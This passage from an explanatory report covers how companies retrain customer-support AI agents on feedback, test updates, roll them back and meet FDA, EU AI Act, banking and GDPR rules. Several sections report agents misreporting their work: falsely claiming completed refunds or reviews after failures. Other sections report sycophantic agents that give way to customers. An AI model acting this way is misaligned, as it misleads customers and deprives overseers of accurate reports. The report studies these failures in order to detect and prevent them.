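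None of these studies tested whether a support agent becomes more willing to grant invalid refunds after many updates. A company can test this by giving each version of the agent the same invalid refund requests.

### Choosing what the agent learns from

When a reaction is unclear, the safest choice is to leave it out of training. Li and colleagues also note that some feedback is too ambiguous or contradictory to show what a better answer would be. Leaving reactions out has a drawback, as the fading agents in the shop suggest. A company can make up for some of the lost examples by checking conversations against its records, including conversations with customers who left without commenting.

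The program that judges the feedback should be separate from the agent, and the company should not retrain it automatically with each update, because the agent and its judge can then drift together. A fixed judge still needs checking, since it will repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Reviewers can take 100 successful and 100 failed conversations of one type and count how many of each the judge accepts. If it accepts 45 of the successful refunds and 50 of the failed ones, J, the first acceptance rate minus the second, is −0.05, and the company should stop using those reactions for training. If J is only slightly above zero, reviewers need a larger sample. They should also check each type of request separately, because the judge in the customer service test was useful for retail but misleading for airlines.

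Early updates need the most care, because one bad example can make up a large part of a small batch. Replay can then train the agent on the same error again in later updates. The agent that the strict reader ruined on its first night kept replaying the bad examples for all 60 days. When someone finds a mislabelled conversation, engineers should delete it from the replay data and consider restoring a checkpoint from before the agent trained on it.

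Kongsilp also recommends balancing replay across types of request, but hasn't tested whether this prevents narrowing.

Users may also give dishonest feedback. A company can limit how much any one account contributes to an update, require a matching record before training on praise, and have a person review sudden changes in ratings. With 10,000 rated conversations and a limit of five per account, one account can supply at most 0.05% of the examples.

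## Testing and releasing an updated agent

Any update can break something the old version did well, so a company needs to test each new version before most customers use it and keep checking it afterwards. In order, the company should:

1. run the old and new versions on a fixed test set that the learning loop never trains on;
2. audit the new version's answers to fresh conversations;
3. break the results down by customer group and type of request;
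4. test for sycophancy and false claims of success;
5. have experts try the new version;
6. release it to a small share of customers and compare their outcomes with those of other customers;
7. monitor it after full release, and roll it back if necessary.

At the support-agent company Fin, every change, even to one line of the agent's instructions, has to pass a replay of past conversations, an A/B test and a monitored rollout, according to the company's *why not just ship it*. On the podcast The Experimentation Edge, Fin scientist Pedro Tabacof guessed that only 20% to 30% of the company's A/B tests end in a release. An engineer's belief that a change is an improvement is therefore weak evidence that it is one.

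### A test set the loop never trains on

Each test case needs a customer's request, the state of a test booking system and the correct outcome. The test set should cover common requests, rare ones where mistakes are serious, and requests that earlier versions got wrong. Engineers must keep these cases out of the training data, along with near-copies such as a second conversation about the same booking. Otherwise a new version can score well by reproducing answers it was trained on.

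*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a set of tests whenever the model, instructions, search ranking or main documents change. Engineers check the new version for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private data. Its wording can differ from the old version's.

*Alteron* (2026) is a tool for testing text classifiers, which have far fewer ways to fail than a support agent. It stores its test set with a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents, so that any later edit can be detected. Its developers ran four successive versions of a classifier on the same set. Across the three updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Compressing the model into a smaller one caused the most regressions.

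A test set can lose its value even if nobody trains on it directly. If engineers read every failure and write training examples to fix it, the score will rise faster than the quality of service. A company can keep a second set hidden from the engineers and use it only for important releases. When a policy changes, someone has to correct the affected test answers and run every version of the agent on the corrected set.

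An agent's old test scores can go out of date because a supplier may change the model behind it without notice. In a small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database task passed every check with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one check the next, though random variation could explain a single case. Whatever the cause, running the old version again alongside the new one makes the comparison fair.

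### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the old version is 95% accurate and the company wants to notice if the new one is only 93% accurate. At the 5% significance level, two equally accurate versions will look different in about one test out of twenty. With 80% power, a real fall of this size will show up in four tests out of five. If each version handles different conversations, the number needed per version is:

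n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / (0.95 − 0.93)² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall of one point instead of two takes almost four times as many conversations.

Running both versions on the same cases usually takes fewer, because a difficult case is then difficult for both. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the standard method, McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong. The more often the versions agree, the fewer cases the company needs to detect the same two-point fall:

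| Only the old version is right | Only the new version is right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | About 780 |
| 4% | 2% | About 1,180 |
| 6.65% | 4.65% | About 2,200 |

If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, testing both on the same cases would save nothing, as the last row shows. But an updated agent normally shares most of its mistakes with the version it came from.

An agent can also answer the same request differently each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for tests that run each case several times. Repetition reduces the noise from varying answers, but it can't make up for too few cases. The company also learns less from ten versions of one refund request than from ten unrelated requests.

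Fin replays a few thousand past conversations through the old and new versions of the agent, with the same inputs for both. The logs contain only customers' responses to the old agent, so if the new version asks a different question, the customer's recorded next message may not answer it. Replays are therefore good for testing the next reply, but testing a whole conversation requires a real or simulated customer.

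### Regressions behind an unchanged average

An updated agent can answer 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly, the same number as the old version, even if it fixed 40 old failures and broke 40 cases that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures these new failures with the negative flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. In this example, it is 40 out of 950, or 4.2%.

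Sheng and Lu studied updates to small open models. On one programming test, the old versions solved 121 to 296 of the problems analysed, and each update broke 17 to 40 of those. The researchers looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update would break, so that software could send risky requests to the old version. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the probabilities the two versions gave an answer helped more often on difficult maths and code. No signal worked everywhere, so a company can't yet use one in place of testing.

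Some broken cases will be noise. Engineers can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If 25 correct answers become wrong on the second run, the update probably explains only about 15 of the 40 broken cases. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression in an agent as a statistically significant fall in quality, so a single changed answer doesn't count.

*CASPER* (2026) tracks regressions by slice, a group of related cases. If 25 of the 40 broken cases are among the test's 60 requests to correct a passenger's name, the new version has become worse at correcting names, even if it also fixes 40 unrelated answers.

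### Losses too small to notice

Suppose the company accepts any weekly update whose accuracy is no more than half a percentage point below the previous version's. Twenty updates can all pass this test and together reduce accuracy from 95% to 85%.

Requiring statistical significance doesn't solve the problem, because with 2,200 conversations per version, a half-point fall has only about an 11% chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 31,000 conversations per version every week.

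The better solution is to compare each version with a frozen baseline as well as with its predecessor. After four updates, the total loss in this example is two points, and the same test of 2,200 conversations has an 80% chance of detecting it. After ten updates, the loss is five points, which the test will almost certainly detect. The company should set a limit for the total loss across updates, such as one point below the baseline.

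A significance test can also make a doubtful update look safe. If each version scores 95% on its own set of 2,200 conversations, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.3 points, so the new version could be a point worse. The company should decide how large a drop in score it can accept, then release the update only if the margin of error rules out a larger one.

The original baseline can become too easy to beat. If the agent starts at 95%, improves to 97% and then slips back to 95%, it still matches the original version. Keeping the best version so far as a second baseline would show the drop.

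### Fresh conversations and the errors of judges

A fixed test set gradually stops resembling what customers ask about, so each release also needs testing on a random sample of recent requests, including ones from customers who left no rating. Reviewers should be able to check the policy and the booking records, and shouldn't know which version wrote each answer.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels carry over into any automatic judge a company checks against them. Having two people independently label part of the sample gives some idea of how common these errors are.

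A model judge can score many more conversations, but its mistakes can hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The difference between these two rates, J, is 0.55. The judge will give an agent with 95% accuracy a score of 92.25%, and one with 93% accuracy a score of 91.15%. The real fall of two points shrinks to 1.1 (2 × 0.55), and detecting it takes about 9,900 conversations per version instead of 2,200.

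*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct the score using cases that people have also labelled:

true accuracy = (judge's score − share of wrong answers accepted) / J

For the old version, this gives (0.9225 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 95%. The margin of error has to include uncertainty in both the score and the judge's error rates.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose training has made the new version sound more confident, and the judge now accepts 60% of its wrong answers. The new version's score is 92.55%, slightly above the old version's, although its real accuracy is two points lower. Using the old error rates to correct this score gives 95.5%, which makes the mistake worse.

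Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in a real comparison. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one look clearly worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model. Successive versions of one agent are more alike than these two models, but training on customers' reactions can change the qualities that mislead a judge.

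Replacing the judge changes the scores too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on the same pairs of answers. One of the more accurate ones, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Asking the weakest judge five times and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. A company that adopts a new judge should therefore rescore the old version and the frozen baseline with it.

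A judge can also be too strict. Fin's staff once compared their judges' verdicts with human labels and found that the agent followed businesses' instructions much better than the verdicts had indicated. Without that check, the company would have kept blocking good changes.

### Results for different customers and tasks

An agent that works well on average can still work badly for some customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to complete shopping-support tasks with the same agent. Among participants in the United States, it completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, so the gap may be a different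 size with current agents.

Companies rarely know a customer's dialect, but they can compare the agent's results across languages, channels, and request types, and between short or informal messages and long ones. Small groups need extra test cases because a group that makes up 5% of a 2,200-conversation sample contributes only 110 conversations, which gives its accuracy a margin of error of about four points.

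Checking many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if nothing has changed. If a group's results look worse, engineers should retest that group on new cases before deciding that the update harmed it. If the possible harm is serious, they should hold the release during the retest.

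### Tests for sycophancy and false claims of success

To test for sycophancy, the company can give the agent the same invalid refund request from a calm customer, a friendly one and one who argues for several turns. The correct answer is the same each time. The test also needs customers who correct a real mistake by the agent, because an agent that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score. These cases should also include customer histories and stored memories.

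Engineers need to make tools fail to test whether an agent falsely claims success. They can make the booking system return an error, time out or complete only half of a request, then check whether the agent tells the customer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated support conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed retail cases, but in only 3% of failed telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result.

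Advani labelled a conversation a false success if the task had failed but the agent's last message claimed completion. In some of these conversations, the agent may have taken the wrong action and honestly reported what it did. A program checking for these failures therefore has to compare the final state of the booking with the request, as well as look for a successful tool call.

Model judges were poor at detecting false successes. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled even judges whose instructions included the full task. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. A simple classifier based on words and phrases reached 83% on new tasks. It is useful for choosing which conversations to audit, but it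 shouldn't become part of the reward, because the agent could learn to avoid the phrases it detects.

Newer agents also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files. The agent left some files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file.

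Reviewing files is different from customer support, so these rates don't apply there, but the same method can be used. If an agent tells a customer "I've checked all your bookings", software can compare that statement with the bookings the agent opened.

If an agent makes no false claims in 1,000 tests, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a company with 100,000 similar conversations a month would have about 300 false claims a month.

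### Simulated customers and expert trials

Unlike a recorded customer, a simulated one can respond to whatever the new version says. But simulated customers are often too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the models. People wrote short messages far more often, while the models tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when something went wrong.

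The automatic scoring in these tasks had problems too. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to have been successful. Some agents may have found a valid solution that the check didn't allow, and some people may have been unable to tell that the agent had failed. A reviewer would need to read the conversations to tell these cases apart.

The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks. If people and simulators disagree about which version is better, the company shouldn't rely on the simulated result.

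*SimulatorArena* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion, that simulators based on detailed user profiles can be a cheap and effective substitute for people. Whether a company can rely on them depends largely on how it checks them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users. Three published checking methods detected five or six of the faults, and a fourth detected none. None of the four detected when a simulator favoured one agent, and some gave higher overall scores to simulators that approved broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they had also designed the faults.

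Before relying on a test, engineers can run it on an agent they have deliberately broken, such as one that promises a refund to every customer who asks. If the broken agent passes, the test needs fixing.

Experts should then use the new version. Support workers, policy specialists and people who handle complaints can try difficult requests on both versions without knowing which is which. They should write down specific concerns, because a remark that the agent "feels off" is easy to overrule. The team should test for each concern before release. OpenAI gave a favourable A/B test more weight than testers' unease when it released the flattering model.

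The experts need to use the version that customers will get. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in March and April 2026. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning. It got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because staff were running experiments that customers didn't have. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

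Another of the three changes was an instruction to the agent to keep its answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic reversed it four days after release. Weeks of testing can miss a problem if none of the tests covers it.

### What should block a release

The company should write down its reasons for blocking a release before anyone sees the results:

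| Evidence | Block the release if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tests can't rule out an unacceptable loss against the previous version or the frozen baseline |
| Regressions | One type of request has clearly become worse, even if the average hasn't |
| False claims | The agent claims success after failures more often than before, or repeatedly invents refunds or bookings |
| Sycophancy | The agent gives way to wrong claims more often than the frozen baseline does |
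| Safety and privacy | The agent makes a serious new error, such as revealing another customer's details |
| Expert trial | A specific, serious concern is still unresolved |
| Live test | Repeat contacts, complaints or errors have clearly increased, whatever has happened to CSAT |
| Rollback | Engineers haven't shown that they can restore the old version |

Fin's rules forbid knowingly releasing a change that lowers the resolution rate or increases hallucinations. In 2024, Fin tried giving its agent the whole conversation instead of a summary. Positive feedback rose sharply, but the agent also started telling customers that it had processed refunds, which it had no way to do. Fin blocked the release and spent about two months revising the instructions. Tabacof says the final version kept about half of the gain in positive feedback without the extra hallucinations. The other half may have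 come from customers pleased by false promises.

The rule about resolutions could sometimes block a good update. An agent that starts admitting its failures will send more customers to support workers, and fewer customers will leave believing that it solved their problem, so its resolution rate could fall. A company with such a rule should count confirmed resolutions separately from assumed ones.

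### A live test with conflicting results

Offline tests can't show how customers will respond, so the next step is a limited release. Fin sometimes starts at 0%, running the change without showing customers the result, which reveals crashes and delays. Fin then releases the change to 1% of customers and increases the share in stages.

How long each stage takes depends on the company's size. Fin can collect millions of samples in a few days. For a company with 100,000 conversations a month, 1% is about 33 conversations a day, enough to notice a common, obvious fault but not a small drop in accuracy.

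In the A/B test, software should assign each customer to a version at random and keep them on it. If it assigned each conversation separately, a customer could get a false promise from the new version and return to complain to the old one. Analysts also need to account for the fact that conversations with the same customer aren't independent.

Suppose each version handles 10,000 conversations from different customers, and 1,000 customers in each group answer the survey. The company also counts repeat contacts within 14 days:

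| Measure | Old version | New version | Number per version | z | Likely range of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAT | 82% | 85% | 1,000 ratings | 1.8 | −0.3 to +6.3 points |
| Repeat contact | 12% | 14% | 10,000 conversations | 4.2 | +1.1 to +2.9 points |

The z value is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. For CSAT, the standard error is √(0.835 × 0.165 × 2 / 1,000), or 1.66 points, so z is 3 / 1.66, or 1.81. A result needs a z of at least 1.96 to be significant at the 5% level, so the rise in CSAT is inconclusive.

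For repeat contact, the standard error is √(0.13 × 0.87 × 2 / 10,000), or 0.48 points. A z of 4.2 would occur by chance less than once in 30,000 tests. The company has clear evidence of harm, because about 200 more customers had to come back with the same problem.

Even if more ratings confirmed the three-point rise in CSAT, it wouldn't cancel the harm. The new version may just be better at reassuring customers whose problems it hasn't solved. The old version should stay in place while reviewers read some of the repeat contacts to find the cause.

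The test also needs a fixed plan. Fin's scientists choose the main measure and sample size in advance, run tests for whole weeks because customers behave differently at weekends, and sometimes repeat a test with a surprising result. Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good makes false discoveries more likely. However, a test should be stopped at any time if there are warnings of serious harm.

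Because slower replies can earn more positive feedback, Fin sometimes adds a third group that gets the new version at the old speed. If ratings fall only in the group that gets faster replies, the speed is probably the cause.

### When outcomes arrive after the next update

If a company enrols customers for a week and then waits 14 days for repeat contacts, the test takes three weeks. A company that updates its agent weekly will have trained three more versions by then. One that updates every five hours could have released 67 versions during the 14-day wait.

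The simplest solution is to release less often, perhaps once a month. Each version then gets a full test, but customers wait longer for improvements and the training data grows older. Corrections to policy articles can still be made between releases.

With delayed promotion, engineers keep training new versions but give them to only a small share of customers. A version reaches everyone else once its 14-day results are available. This protects most customers and keeps new feedback coming, but later versions may inherit a fault nobody has found yet. If a version fails its delayed test, engineers should restart training from the last approved version, without the failed version's unchecked conversations.

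A third option is to release small updates after automatic checks and hold a full review every few weeks. The automatic checks should cover the fixed test set, false claims, serious regressions and the total decline in performance from the frozen baseline. The full review adds audits, expert trials and delayed outcomes. Between reviews, new kinds of fault can reach users, because automatic checks find only the faults they were designed to find. Cursor's staff, for example, had to notice for themselves that their agent was making fewer edits.

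Keeping some customers on the last fully reviewed version makes this option safer. If a company with 100,000 conversations a month keeps 5% of them on that version, it can detect a rise in repeat contact from 12% to about 13.3% with 80% power. The comparison measures the combined effect of every update since the review, even if none of them had a proper live test. Both versions should use the current policy documents so that no customer gets outdated information.

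*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in health apps and other systems that learn from people. The system learns while in use, and people analyse the results and revise it between deployments. The two can overlap, as they do in delayed promotion.

Early signs can shorten the wait. Repeat contacts within two days might predict those within 14, which the company can check against its past releases. A new version could still change that relationship. For example, if it tells customers to allow ten days for a refund that never arrives, they may not contact the company again within two days. Delaying promotion is therefore the safest choice for an agent that moves money or changes bookings. Automatic checks are easier to justify for advice that customers can try within minutes.

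### Monitoring and rollback

After full release, the company should keep auditing a random sample of conversations, because even a small sample can reveal a large failure. *AgentAssay* opens with the example of an agent that directs 93% of support requests correctly until a supplier changes its model and accuracy falls to 71%. The company running it finds out only when complaints surge. Reviewers checking 50 requests a day would normally have found about 46 directed correctly. After the change they would have found about 35, which is far outside the usual variation. The same sample could miss a fall from 95% to 93% for weeks.

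Complaints are a less reliable warning. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing early reports about its coding tool from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in August 2025, when several weeks passed between the first reports and the investigation that found the bugs.

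Such problems are easier to trace when companies link every conversation and rating to the exact version of the agent involved, as AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* recommends. It also advises companies to monitor automatic quality scores, users' ratings, users' behaviour and business results together, and to send serious reports straight to a reviewer. For example, a report that one customer saw another person's booking needs immediate attention, even if every average is normal.

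Rolling back an update means restoring everything that changed. Instructions written for a new model may work badly with the old one, so engineers should save the model, instructions, tools and search settings as one release. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes a product that groups changes this way and lets a business pause or undo a rollout. A company that deploys an agent should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, and practise rolling back. Policy documents may need to stay current even when everything else is rolled back.

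After restoring the old version, staff still have to find the customers who received false promises and correct their bookings or refunds. Engineers also need to delete any misleading memories the withdrawn version stored and keep its unchecked conversations out of the training data. They should add the conversations that revealed the fault to the fixed test set, along with the correct outcomes.

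## Who approves an update, and what the rules require

When an updated agent passes its tests, someone has to decide whether the approval for the old version covers the new one. No law settles this for most support agents, so the company has to set its own rule. It can borrow from official rules for medical devices, high-risk AI systems and banks' models. These offer three options: review every change, review only material changes, or approve a defined range of changes in advance.

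### Three ways to decide

A company that updates its agent twice a year can have people review every change. But if a full review takes two weeks and retraining produces a new version every week, reviewers finish 26 of the year's 52 versions. The company then has to combine updates, or people will start approving versions they haven't examined. Automatic tests can still cover every change, as they do at Fin.

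Reviewing only material changes saves time, but someone has to define "material". The size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect. One instruction to keep answers short measurably worsened Anthropic's coding tool, while a retrained search component may change nothing that customers notice. The people who want to release an update also have a reason to call it minor. Minor updates can add up to a major one, so the company needs a limit on the total change since the last full review.

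Reviewers can approve updates in advance by agreeing which changes engineers may make and which tests each change must pass. Engineers can release an update that stays within those limits, and any other update gets a full review. This suits frequent retraining, but it works only for changes that someone can describe beforehand.

### The FDA's plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out the third option in most detail. A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from new data could need many such applications. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes authorised along with the device. The FDA's reissued guidance (2025)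 keeps the plan's three parts:

- a description of each planned modification;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modifications;
- an impact assessment, which covers their benefits and risks and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The 2024 text recommends limiting modifications to a few specific ones that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data of the same type may qualify, but the device must keep its intended use. The description should state how often updates are expected and whether software or a person will implement them. The FDA will consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.

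The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. Engineers must keep the test data separate from the training data, and compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. They set the pass marks in advance. If a modification fails and is itself the cause, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the modification.

The impact assessment covers each modification alone, how one affects another, and the effect of all of them together. The combined effect matters because changes that are safe separately can be harmful together.

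A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application before releasing the change. Selling the device anyway can be illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### What would carry over to a support agent

A travel company could write a similar plan for its refund agent. "Improve the agent using customer feedback" would be too vague. "Retrain once a month on up to 10,000 conversations that match the payment records, with the same starting model, reward and tools" gives a reviewer something to approve. The company could sort other changes in the same way:

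| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Correcting a policy article | The person responsible for the policy, after automatic tests |
| Monthly retraining within the agreed limits | Already approved, if every test passes |
| Retraining the search component on the same kinds of document | Already approved, if every test passes |
| Adding thumbs-up ratings to the reward | Full review |
| Replacing the underlying model | Full review |
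| Letting the agent pay refunds without a support worker | Full review |

Setting the pass marks in advance carries over well to deployed agents, since it stops a team from explaining away a bad result. Comparing each update with the original version is also useful here because it catches slow declines.

Other parts are harder to apply to a support agent, which can say almost anything, than to a device that measures one thing in an X-ray. Retraining the agent on refunds might make it flatter customers more when they ask about baggage claims, so the plan's tests have to cover behaviour that nobody meant to change.

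The FDA also expects a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. For many support conversations, the company has only the customer's opinion. Finally, no regulator reads a travel company's plan or punishes departures from it. The team that wrote the plan will also judge its own compliance unless the company assigns someone else.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

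The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

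The fourth paragraph of *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online copy, requires a new assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the same company goes on using it. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That description resembles the FDA's plan, except that a regulator doesn't necessarily review it.

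It is less clear what counts as a system that continues to learn. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a five-hour automatic loop better than an update that engineers prepare each quarter. The distinction may not matter much, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes changes the provider planned in the assessment.

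Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through harder cases using software that ranks job applicants. In one, an employer retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying model, and accuracy changes a lot. Whether either change counts as substantial depends heavily on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers can therefore assess a wide range of changes at the start, or assess a narrow range and expect to repeat the assessment.

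Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. A planned update makes the scores more accurate, but the second system was never tested with the new scores and may perform worse. A support agent can fail the same way if a retrained search component sends unfamiliar documents to an unchanged model.

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to mitigate any such feedback loops that remain. Suppose a loan agent discourages applicants who write in poor English. Fewer of them complete an application, so the next training set contains fewer successful examples from them, and the new version discourages them more. The provider could counter this by having people review a random sample of abandoned applications.

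### Which support agents are high-risk

Most support agents are not high-risk under the Act, because the category depends on what a system is for:

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about orders, bookings and refunds | No |
| Explains the terms of a loan | Generally not |
| Assesses whether a person is creditworthy | Yes |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
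| Decides for a public authority who qualifies for benefits | Yes |
| Infers a caller's anger or satisfaction from their voice | Yes, as emotion recognition |
| Infers satisfaction from the words of a chat | Not for that reason |

Most of these categories come from the Act's Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

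A retraining loop that learns from how callers sound may be high-risk under the EU AI Act, while one that learns from transcripts of the same calls is not. If a call reaches a support worker, the recording also includes the worker's voice, and the Act bans inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Software that scores emotion across the whole recording could therefore break the law even if the company cares only about the customer.

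The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and delayed some of its duties. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for Annex III systems moved back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

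High-risk systems placed on the market before these duties take effect generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. An update can therefore bring an old agent under the Act for the first time.

The Commission's copy of Article 43 does not yet show the Omnibus changes, according to a notice on the page, so anyone checking the law should use the amended text. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act.

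### What bank regulators expect

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011, was the main American guidance on banks' models for fifteen years. It called for banks to validate material changes and review every model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026, though many articles still cite SR 11-7.

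The new guidance has no yearly minimum for validating models. How often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and on how often and how much it changes. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the bank's decisions. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

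A footnote in the regulators' guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance doesn't cover a support agent built on a language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agents themselves.

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its bank examiners that covers customer service. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a 2026 executive order, but it also applies to ordinary agents. It classifies an agent by its authority and the consequences of failure. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, giving a support agent permission to pay refunds is a material change even if its weights stay the same.

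Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may reassess each use before deployment and after material changes. The OCC framework sets no enforceable requirements. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group has published similar material, with questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

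Although the Federal Reserve's guidance excludes agents, its idea of "effective challenge" would work well for them. The people who question a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough authority to get changes made. OpenAI's testers had the expertise to notice that the flattering ChatGPT update felt wrong, but they couldn't stop it. OpenAI has since said that behaviour problems can block a launch.

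### When customers' conversations become training data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. A company can usually use a customer's refund request to answer the customer because this is necessary to perform their contract. Training an agent on the same message is a separate purpose, for which companies generally rely on consent or "legitimate interests".

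The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 explains how to test for legitimate interests. The company identifies a lawful interest, shows that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and weighs the interest against the customer's rights and reasonable expectations. A customer might expect an airline to learn from complaints about its own chatbot, but is less likely to expect a vendor to use the complaint in a product it sells to other airlines.

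Customers can object to training on this basis, so the company has to tell them about it clearly. Pressing a thumbs-up button expresses an opinion about an answer and doesn't count as consent to training. A passenger who mentions cancelling because of cancer treatment, for example, has disclosed health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so the safest course is usually to keep that conversation out of training.

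Removing names may not be enough. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that training a model unlawfully can affect whether a company may lawfully use it later.

In the United States, the vendor's right to reuse conversations can itself create a legal risk. California's wiretapping law requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording or eavesdropping. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies including Verizon sued over Google software that listened to support calls. In February 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI, which made it more like an outside listener than a tool of the company they had phoned. In August 2025, another judge let a similar claim proceed in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, about an AI system that took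 pizza orders by phone. Neither ruling decided the case, but a vendor that gives up the right to train on calls has a stronger defence.

American regulators have also ordered companies to undo training. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' photos. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its handling of children's Alexa recordings, and the order barred it from improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete.

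A company therefore needs to know which conversations each checkpoint was trained on, so that it can go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without particular conversations if a regulator requires it.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

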